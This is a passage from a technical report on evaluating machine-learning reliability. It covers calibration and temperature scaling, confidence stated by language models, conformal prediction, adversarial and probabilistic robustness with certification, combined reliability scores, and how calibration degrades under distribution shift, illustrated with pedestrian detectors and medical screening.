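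A model can also be calibrated on average but badly calibrated for some groups. If a detector gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of day and night images, and is correct on 90% of the day images and 70% of the night images, it is perfectly calibrated overall but ten percentage points overconfident at night. Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, found a real case in American housing data. They used two models to estimate who owns a home, then used the probabilities to estimate the average age of homeowners. The model with the better accuracy, Brier score and ECE gave a biased estimate, while the other gave an unbiased one.

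Their remedy is *local calibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within every subgroup that matters for the task. They also provide a statistical test, which assumes that the model is locally calibrated and looks for evidence against it. The test suits an auditor who wants to prove bias, but passing it doesn't give an engineer enough grounds to rely on the model, because a small sample will often fail to reveal a real problem.

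### Correcting confidence with one number

The usual repair for a miscalibrated neural network is *temperature scaling*. Just before the end of its computation, a classifier has a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class. It turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, and temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

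Say the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 0 for nothing. With $T=1$, the original setting, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. With $T=2$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one pushes the top class towards 100%. (Chatbots have the same setting, but people usually adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied.)

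To find $T$, developers set aside labelled examples that the model didn't train on, run the model on them once and store the logits. They then choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on these examples, without changing the model. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the search is easy because there is exactly one best value as long as the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen with a small set, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure would make the model completely certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above, so that the correction can only reduce confidence.

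Dividing all logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change either. Temperature scaling can therefore reduce model 1's kind of error, but it can't make model 2's confidence any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Temperature scaling works well on test data that resemble the calibration examples. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A more flexible correction raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it had to fit a matrix of about 10,000 numbers using only 5,000 validation images.

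### From overconfident to underconfident

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident, more so than older, smaller ones. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were those with weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers and in language models trained further on multiple-choice questions. ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

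In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent vision models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so the newer model's larger error was also easier to correct.

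Hekler and colleagues don't know what causes the underconfidence. Pretraining on a very large image collection can't fully explain it, since the Vision Transformer had that too. They mention heavy regularisation as one possibility. That would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that baselines trained with a plain objective were overconfident, but nobody has run an experiment to separate the possible causes.

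The pattern also didn't carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, architecture affected calibration more than generation did. The two convolutional networks, one old and one new, were better calibrated than the two transformers. A hospital therefore can't infer a model's calibration on its own scans from results on ImageNet. A temperature fitted on familiar images can also worsen calibration when the images change, as a later section describes.

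### Asking a language model how sure it is

An image classifier computes a probability for each class, but a language model produces text, and there are several ways to get a confidence from it. One uses the probability the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) average these probabilities over the answer and compare the result with the confidence the model states in words. They tested five open models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, on each of four sets of questions.

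Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in front of it. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question, barely better than chance. It had an average of 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, a request for a best guess and a probability. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.70. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt clearly reversed which did better, the token score or stated confidence. Presumably a model that receives a bare question can begin its reply in many ways, so a short answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right.

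The average ECE of the token score was 0.31 with either prompt, but the models were mostly underconfident with the first and always overconfident with the second. ECE does not measure the direction of the error, which would matter a great deal to a system designer.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes less computation and works without access to its internals. Small models give answers that are close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give one near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, specific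 words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects accuracy and resolution. A human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with only 70.5% of answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same with 82.7% right. In the decomposition of the score, outcome uncertainty is 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini, so the volunteer gained about 0.10 from knowing which answers were doubtful, and Gemini only 0.04. Part of the gap comes from the unknowable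 questions, where the stronger models stated 25% but guessed right considerably more often than that.

Training affects stated confidence too. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes training language models for self-consistency, models are often overconfident and reinforcement learning can make this worse. Mattei and Loureiro write that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training but lose some of that calibration later. On the agent tests in the previous section, newer models had improved but were still overconfident about customer-service tasks.

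A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how far its answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as agreement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines agreement with stated confidence. The model usually answers four times, the most common answer is chosen, and its confidence is the average of what the model stated each time it gave that answer. ECE was 17.6% on questions like those in the training data and 30.5% on others. After extra training aimed at calibration, it fell to 9.7% and 18.2%, which are still large errors.

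Measuring agreement between runs takes several times as much computing, and it detects only errors that vary from run to run. The agent in the previous section that always failed the same 20% of tasks could give the same wrong answer to each of them every time, which would count as perfect agreement.

### Declining to answer

A system can use confidence to *abstain*, passing an input to a person or a slower method when confidence is below a threshold. The share of inputs it still answers is its *coverage*, and the error rate among those is its *risk*. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. With a threshold of 90%, model 1 answers 60% of inputs, and its error rate falls from 16% to 10%. Model 2 can only answer everything or nothing. A model with the same accuracy and perfect discrimination could answer 84% of inputs with no errors.

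*Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) points out that calibration scores don't account for the use of confidence to decide when to abstain. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects its output. Whether abstaining helps also depends on what happens next. A clinic can pass a scan to a radiologist if it has enough radiologists for the extra work. An emergency braking system has a second or two to act and no person to defer to, so abstaining in effect means not braking.

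### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the idea from the late 1990s. In its simplest form, developers take $n$ labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. For each, they compute a score of how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right class. To miss the right answer with probability at most $\alpha$, they sort the scores and take as the cutoff $\hat{q}$ the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new input $X$, the set contains every class whose score would be at most $\hat{q}$:

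$$C(X) = \{\,y : 1-p_y(X) \le \hat{q}\,\}, \qquad \Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This is true even if the model is uncalibrated or bad, but a bad model produces large sets, such as "pedestrian, cyclist, traffic cone or nothing".

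It does require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one operational profile meet this condition, but consecutive video frames don't, nor do images from a city not represented in the examples.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80% of driving is by day, a detector can reach 90% coverage by covering 95% of day images and 70% of night images. If one in five objects is a pedestrian and the car brakes whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, a detector with a 10% miss rate over all objects could miss half of the pedestrians and nothing else. Developers can prevent this by computing a separate cutoff from pedestrian examples alone, and they can do the same for night driving if they have enough data. But Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for continuously varying inputs and without assumptions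 about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input and still produce useful sets.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the detector's true coverage is typically within about three points of 90%.

### Does a trustworthy model have to be calibrated?

*U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) argues that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy AI, though many researchers treat it as a requirement. The paper considers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake, that depend on whether a model's score exceeds a threshold. A model is *U-trustworthy* for a class of goals, or utility functions, if, for every goal in that class, it allows decisions at least as good as any other model would.

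The best policy is to act on every input whose true probability is above some level. The paper's main theorem states that a model can support this policy if it ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities, even if its scores are wrong. Some threshold on the scores then selects exactly the right inputs. In a simulation, a miscalibrated model with the right ranking did as well as the best possible model, while a calibrated model with a poor ranking did worse.

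The second half of the claim, that calibration isn't sufficient, is clearly right, as model 2 shows. The first half assumes that somebody finds the best threshold for each model. Suppose missing a pedestrian is nine times as bad as braking unnecessarily, so the car should brake whenever the true probability of a pedestrian is above 10%. Suppose also that a detector ranks objects perfectly but its scores are too high, and the true probability is always the square of the score. A braking module with its threshold at 0.10 would then brake for objects with as little as a 1% chance of being pedestrians. The right threshold is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32.

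To find that number, engineers need labelled examples from real driving that show which score corresponds to a true probability of 10%. This amounts to calibrating the detector at one point. If the cost of braking depends on speed and on how close the next car is, the threshold changes too, and they have to calibrate the detector over a whole range of scores. The theorem allows costs to vary in this way, but only guarantees that the right thresholds exist. An uncalibrated model is therefore enough only if another part of the system calibrates its scores.

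A correct ranking is also not enough when a system combines several sources. If the camera's score is 0.3 and the radar's is 0.6, the camera's ranking of its own images doesn't determine how much weight its 0.3 should get.

Vashistha and Farahi recommend choosing models by AUROC, which here measures how well a model separates the two classes instead of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their evidence from the housing data is weak. The model with the higher AUROC (0.797 against 0.788) also had the higher utility (0.744 against 0.739), but the difference in utility is about the size of the error bars. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a braking system is usable only at thresholds where false alarms are very rare, and a model with a lower overall AUROC can perform better at those thresholds.

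Vashistha and Farahi themselves exclude tasks that need an unbiased estimate of risk, and in their later work on homeowners they require calibration within subgroups for such tasks. The carmaker from the first section has both kinds of task, since it must decide when to brake and also estimate how often the car will fail to brake. Even for the braking decision, AUROC isn't enough to approve an update, because a supplier could deliver a new version of the detector with the same AUROC but generally lower scores. If nobody adjusted the threshold, the car would brake for fewer pedestrians.

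## Measuring robustness to altered inputs

A detector can have a low miss rate and well-calibrated confidence on a set of test images, and still change its answer when dust, glare or an attacker slightly alters one of them. Researchers use the word "robustness" for three different measures of how such changes affect a detector. If the detector correctly finds a pedestrian in a photograph, a security researcher would ask whether any change to the photograph up to a given size makes the detector miss her (*worst-case* robustness). A reliability engineer would ask how likely a miss is when the change is random (*probabilistic* robustness). A developer might add fog, blur and noise to the whole test set and see how much accuracy falls (*average-case* robustness).

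The worst-case and probabilistic tests can give very different results. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and a change to it as a step in some direction. Suppose the detector's answer flips at a flat boundary 0.1 away. A step of length 0.2 straight towards the boundary crosses it. A step of the same length in a random direction typically moves the photograph only $0.2/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.004, towards or away from the boundary, so it practically never crosses. The detector therefore fails the worst-case test on this photograph but passes the probabilistic one almost perfectly. Real boundaries aren't flat, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that harmful changes take little computation to find and rarely turn up by chance unless they are large.

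| Question | Procedure | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, by attack | Search for a harmful change | An upper limit on robustness | Many runs of the model per image |
| Worst case, by certification | Prove that no harmful change exists | A lower limit on robustness | From one run per image to more than anyone can afford |
| Probabilistic | Draw random changes and count failures | A probability of failure | Thousands of runs per image, more if failures are rare |
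| Average case | Test on a fixed set of altered images | The share of accuracy that remains | One run per altered image |

### Attacks and certificates

A worst-case test needs a way to measure the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255 and researchers divide it by 255, so an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 levels, which is hard to see. A classifier $f$ is *ε-robust* at an input $x$ if

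$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

To attack the classifier, a tester calculates which small change to each pixel would most reduce the score of the current answer, applies it, trims the result to stay within the radius, and repeats. If the answer changes, the tester has found an *adversarial example* and proved that the classifier isn't robust at that input. If the answer stays the same, either there is no adversarial example within the radius or the search missed one. Brau and colleagues point out that many defences withstood earlier attacks but failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

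*Certification* proves that no harmful change exists within a given radius of an input. The most direct method is to write the network and the permitted changes as a system of constraints and check them with a solver. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so an exact solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster programs solve a simplified version and sometimes return "unknown". Another method, *randomized smoothing*, runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. A larger majority gives a larger safe radius. The method works with any classifier, but every answer takes many runs, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

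The cheapest method uses the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If $M$ is the margin between the highest score and the runner-up, then no change with an $L_2$ length below

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can flip the answer. The margin comes out of a single run. The difficulty is that for an ordinary network, nobody knows a useful value of $L$. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a photograph, yet a change of length 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network designed to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24. Developers have to build the limit into every layer and then train the network to produce large margins, which usually makes it less accurate.

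Attacks and certificates can be combined to bound how often a classifier is both right and robust. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 images right, an attack changes its answer on 300 of those, and a certifier proves another 400 safe. Then it is both right and robust on between 40% and 60% of the images, because the other 200 it got right were neither broken by the attack nor proved safe.

Certifiers are programs and can have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a team that formally checked one certifier and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier reported a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although harmful changes existed within the certified radius.

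### Stable answers and right answers

A certificate proves that an output is stable, but the output may still be wrong. If a detector confidently labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, a certificate shows that the label will stay the same under any alteration of the image within the radius. The classifier from the first section that outputs "dog" for every picture is robust at every input and every radius.

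The remedy is to count only inputs where the classifier is both right and robust. Some researchers call this *astuteness*, meaning robustness to the true label, and most papers on attacks call it robust accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(f,\varepsilon) = \Pr\bigl(f(X)=Y \text{ and } f \text{ is ε-robust at } X\bigr)$$

If a test set contains ten classes in equal numbers, including dogs, a classifier that labels every input "dog" has a robustness of 100% and an astuteness of 10%. Dong and colleagues use the opposite quantity, "unastuteness", in their reliability assessment.

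Measuring astuteness requires true labels, so testers can compute it on a labelled test set but not for a new image on the road. It also assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the radius, which isn't always true. A distant pedestrian at dusk might differ from the background by fewer than 8 brightness levels. A change of 8/255 could then erase her from the image, and a detector that still answered "pedestrian" would be guessing.

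### What current models achieve

The best accuracy measured under attack on CIFAR-10, the set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes that most of this research uses, is about 74% at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. According to Brau and colleagues, reaching it took 300 million computer-generated training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The developers extrapolate that reaching their predicted ceiling of about 90% would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers a set of robust models that score between 27% and 64% under attack and between 82% and 94% on unaltered images. It also compares them with ordinary models of the same architecture and finds that robust training substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

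Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation radius, so a supplier's figure means little without it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one training method gives a robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

Certified accuracies are lower. The best earlier certified model listed in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reaches 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ radius of 108/255, with 71.6% on unaltered images. This requirement is much weaker than the one used to test the 74% model, because a change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each by about 2 levels instead of 8. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one recent model gets 41.2% of unaltered images right and has a certified accuracy of 12.1% at the largest radius listed. Hu and colleagues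 built certified networks with one to two billion parameters, which raised certified accuracy on the full ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier models of the same kind. Accuracy was still rising with size.

Most recent language models and many vision models are transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness certificates as large as those for convolutional networks. So for most models that people would now put into a product, evidence about worst-case robustness comes mainly from attacks.

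### The probability of a harmful change

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests suit security, where somebody is looking for the one change that works, while safety in ordinary use depends on how common harmful changes are. Write $q(x' \mid x)$ for the probability density of the altered input $x'$ when the original is $x$, and let $S(x,x')$ be 1 if the model gives both the same answer and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic robustness at $x$, within a radius $\gamma$, is

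$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = \int_{d(x,x')\le\gamma} S(x,x')\,q(x' \mid x)\,dx'$$

This covers a single input. Weighting every input by its share of the operational profile gives a figure for the whole model:

$$\text{PR}(\gamma) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \text{PR}(x,\gamma)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Like the worst-case definition, this one measures stability, so the "dog" classifier scores 1. Comparing the model's answer with the true label of $x$ instead measures astuteness, the probability that the model is right on a randomly altered input. If the altered inputs together have the same distribution as the inputs in real use, this probability equals $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the probability of failure on demand from the first section. A later section describes how engineers use it in an argument about a whole system.

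The simplest way to estimate the inner integral is to draw random changes and count failures, so the rule of three applies. Showing that fewer than one change in a million is harmful takes about three million runs without a failure for a single image. Zhao lists several methods that need fewer runs. In *adaptive multilevel splitting*, the tester draws, for example, 1,000 random changes, keeps the 100 that bring the model closest to failing, generates 1,000 new ones from those, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so six rounds reach one in a million. Generating the new changes takes extra runs, but the total is still far below three million.

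An average over inputs can also hide failures on the inputs that matter. If 999 images are completely stable and one fails half the time, $\text{PR}$ is 0.9995, even if that one image shows a person in a wheelchair. Some researchers therefore report the average over only the worst few percent of changes, a measure between the probabilistic and worst-case ones.

Developers can train for probabilistic robustness directly, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a method that needs considerably less computation than *adversarial training*, in which the model trains on images altered by attacks. But *PRBench* (2025), the first benchmark to compare training methods for probabilistic robustness, finds that adversarial training often improves it too. Zhao reports that methods designed for probabilistic robustness, by contrast, have done little against attacks.

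### Pixel distance and physical change

Both kinds of test usually describe changes in pixel values, whereas a car has to cope with rain, low sun and a camera that has slipped in its mount. Limits on pixel values don't correspond well to these conditions. If a cloud darkens a scene by 20 brightness levels, the picture looks almost the same, but the change is two and a half times the usual $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, it is about ten times the $L_2$ radius of 108/255. If vibration shifts the image sideways by one pixel, values along every sharp edge can change by 100 levels or more. A certificate for 8/255 covers neither change, though it covers an enormous number of patterns that no weather or lens would produce, because they require separate control of each pixel.

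Those patterns matter if an attacker can edit the image file. CSET describes such attacks as important for content moderation, where people try to get forbidden pictures past a filter, but typically less applicable to medical imaging.

For physical changes, researchers can replace pixel distance with a quantity that an engineer could measure, such as an angle of rotation. They can then estimate how often the detector fails when the camera's tilt varies by up to two degrees, using a distribution of tilts taken from real cars. Zhao recommends deriving the radius from the system's specification and the distribution from its operational profile. Of the 15 papers he lists on estimating probabilistic robustness, only two consider changes such as rotation. Most of the others use random pixel noise, perhaps because it is easy to generate.

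### A fixed set of corruptions

Average-case tests imitate physical conditions. ImageNet-C, the best-known example, contains the ImageNet test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression, each at several strengths. One simple score is a model's accuracy on the altered images divided by its accuracy on the originals. The prompt and fault robustness scores for agents in an earlier section are ratios of the same kind.

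Dividing by the original accuracy separates robustness from general ability, but it can reward the worse model. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and one that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.90, although the first still gets more of the altered images right. A buyer needs the accuracies as well as the ratio. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it covers only the corruptions on the list, at the strengths on the list, and it weights them equally. A car in Bergen meets far more rain than JPEG compression. (Natural differences, such as another hospital's scanner, are the subject of the next section.)

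### Five measures on 500 models

The Stanford study from the first section, in which five measures of model quality mostly failed to move together, is Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*. It used 234 existing models and 287 new ones. The team converted each measure into a score of at most about 1 and averaged the five with equal weights:

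| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | Share of right answers |
| Accuracy on shifted data | Ratio to accuracy on familiar data, averaged over three shifts |
| Robustness to attack | Ratio to accuracy on familiar data, at an $L_\infty$ radius of 3/255 |
| Calibration | 1 minus twice the average ECE on familiar and shifted data |
| Detecting foreign data | AUROC for telling foreign from familiar inputs, averaged over four methods |

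Corso and colleagues tested whether the measures were correlated by grouping the models by training approach and subtracting each group's average, which left only differences within groups. For most pairs of measures, one then explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. Accuracy on shifted data was related to calibration in all three tasks, and models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be slightly less robust to attack.

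Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not change the other measures. Only adversarial training consistently made models more robust to attack, and it took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Pretraining and some other changes each improved several measures. The combined score rose by about 0.12 on average with ensembles (several models whose outputs are averaged), and by about 0.08 each with pretraining and augmentation (adding edited copies of the training images). All three figures compare the best model in a group with the best baseline, which favours groups with many models. CSET reports no clear benefit to calibration from augmentation, while the paper reports that augmentation improved calibration more than any other measure.

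### What a combined score can mean

The formulas have an odd consequence. Consider the "dog" classifier on ten equally common classes, and let it always state a confidence of 10%. Its accuracy is 0.1. That accuracy doesn't drop under shift or attack, so it gets 1 for both, and it is perfectly calibrated, so it gets another 1. It can't recognise foreign data, but guessing earns an AUROC of 0.5. Its combined score is

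$$\frac{0.1+1+1+1+0.5}{5} = 0.72$$

Anyone who checked this classifier's accuracy would reject it, but the same arithmetic applies to less obvious cases. A model that scores 0.9 on four measures and 0 against attacks also averages 0.72, as does one that scores 0.72 on all five. The first might be the better choice for reading hospital scans, but it would be useless as a content filter.

There is still a reasonable case for such scores. A team that has to pick one model out of hundreds must trade the measures off somehow, and a formula makes the trade-offs explicit and repeatable. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a more careful version, called QUBA, from tests of 326 image classifiers on nine measures. Averaging raw values would let the measures with the widest range dominate, and averaging ranks would change every model's score whenever a new model joined.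 They instead express each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model, then take a weighted mean:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's value on measure $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the measure's mean and standard deviation over the collection, and $w_i$ is its weight. The ranking hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models.

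A ranking can be stable even if its weights are questionable. One of the nine measures is the number of parameters, where fewer is better, and by default it counts as much as robustness to attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar image styles combined, so a model can compensate for poor robustness by being small. The top models also differ greatly in calibration error, which is 0.0130 for the second-best and 0.0023 for the third-best, so a system that acts on confidence might do better with the third. Hesse and colleagues encourage users to change the weights, but a score relative to the average model can't show that any model is good enough.

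Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the measures move together, and their newer result at first seems to contradict the Stanford one. Most of the nine measures improved together, except for calibration and the number of parameters. The results differ partly because Hesse and colleagues compared all models directly, without subtracting group averages, so a strategy that improves everything, such as training on more data, makes the measures rise together. That correlation is real and useful to someone choosing among all available models, but less useful to a developer deciding between two versions of the same model.

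The two studies also use different standards for what counts as a relationship. With 326 models, a correlation of about 0.11 is statistically significant, although it explains only about 1% of the variation. A correlation of 0.4 would be highly significant for Hesse and colleagues, but it would explain 16% of the variation, which is below the 20% that Corso and colleagues describe as weak.

The newer study supports keeping the three questions apart, since it found no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. Across 11 pairs of models, adversarial training raised the share of accuracy that survived an attack from 0.12 to 0.52, while the share that survived corruption went from 0.66 to 0.62. On 19 other models, a longer training recipe without attacked images raised the first share from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut the second from 0.50 to 0.06, with almost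 no change in ordinary accuracy. Some of that gain against attacks may only mean that the attacks worked less well on these models, though Hesse and colleagues report very similar overall conclusions with a stronger set of attacks.

A carmaker could still use a combined score to choose among the detectors that meet the minimum on every measure the braking system depends on. These minimums would have to come from an analysis of that system. Corso and colleagues set no minimums because acceptable failure rates vary so much between fields. Some medical uses, for instance, can tolerate far higher failure rates than aviation when the alternative treatment is also risky.

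## How accuracy and calibration degrade when conditions change

Adding fog or noise to test images covers only some of the ways a new setting can differ from the old one. A hospital may buy a model trained on sicker patients than its own, or its doctors may define the disease differently. Accuracy usually falls in such cases, and the model's confidence may or may not fall too, depending on what has changed.

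### Four kinds of change

A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates $\Pr(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer $y$ given the input $x$. New conditions can affect this estimate in different ways.

| What changes | Example for a pedestrian detector | Can confidence reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are common | More driving at night | Yes, if the model is calibrated separately by day and by night |
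| How common each outcome is | A road where few of the objects that the radar flags are pedestrians | Not from a single image, but arithmetic can correct it |
| The relation between input and outcome | The carmaker decides that people on e-scooters now count as pedestrians | No |
| How much evidence the input contains | Mud on the lens | Yes, if the loss is visible in the image |

A change in the mix of inputs can break calibration even if $\Pr(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The earlier detector reported 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time on average, but 90% of the time by day and 70% at night. If four in five images are taken at night, its accuracy falls to 74% while its confidence stays at 80%. A detector that reported 90% confidence by day and 70% at night would have stayed calibrated.

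When the relation between input and outcome changes, a detector still gives the same output for the same image of a person on an e-scooter, even if the correct output is now different. No training method can prevent this, and only labels collected after the change can reveal it.

Mud on a camera lens is easier to handle than a misaligned camera, because a model can learn to give blurred images lower confidence. If somebody knocks the camera sideways and a pedestrian ends up just outside the frame, the image looks normal and nothing in it indicates that evidence is missing.

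Real moves usually combine several of these changes. Another hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and less of the disease.

### A rarer disease

Suppose a model is calibrated in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are ill, and a screening programme then uses it on a population where 1% are ill. Suppose nothing else differs, so ill patients' scores have the same distribution in both places, and so do healthy patients' scores.

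The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy. For a score $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{ill}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{healthy}\mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(s\mid \text{ill})}{\Pr(s\mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{ill})}{\Pr(\text{healthy})}$$

In the clinic, a score of 0.50 means odds of 1, and the base odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The middle ratio is therefore 9, so ill patients receive this score nine times as often as healthy ones. That ratio stays the same in the screening programme, but the base odds are now 1/99. The new odds are $9 \times 1/99 = 1/11$, a probability of 1/12, or about 8%.

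The move divides the odds for every patient by 11. A score of 0.90 now means a 45% chance of being ill, and a score of 0.99 means 90%. Dividing all the odds by the same number doesn't change the order of the patients, so the model's AUROC for separating ill from healthy patients is the same in both places. But a doctor who treats everyone with a score above 0.50 would now treat some people with only about an 8% chance of being ill. To keep treating only people whose chance is above 50%, the doctor would have to raise the threshold to about 0.92.

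Accuracy may not reveal the problem either. If the model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, its accuracy is 89% in the clinic and 90% in the screening programme, but the share of flagged patients who are ill falls from 47% to 7.5%.

Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the scores. Otherwise it is sometimes possible to estimate the base rate without labels. If the model flags a share $h$ of ill patients, a share $f$ of healthy ones, and a share $r$ of everybody in the new population, the new base rate is

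$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

Here the model would flag 10.7% of the screened population, so the estimated prevalence is $(0.107-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)$, or 1%. When the disease is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false-positive rate. If the model flags 11% of healthy people in the new population instead of 10%, the same formula gives 2.4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines the same problem in language models that grade other models' answers. In its simulations, the share of right answers differed between the calibration data and the test data, while the judge's error rates stayed fixed. Estimates that assumed the share was unchanged were biased, but an estimate that relied only on the judge's error rates was not.

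### Fewer frames, similar confidence

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested how a model's confidence changed when it was given fewer video frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from 6. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80, while its average probability for the chosen answer, which Ortiz measured with a separate prompt, rose slightly from 0.870 to 0.876.

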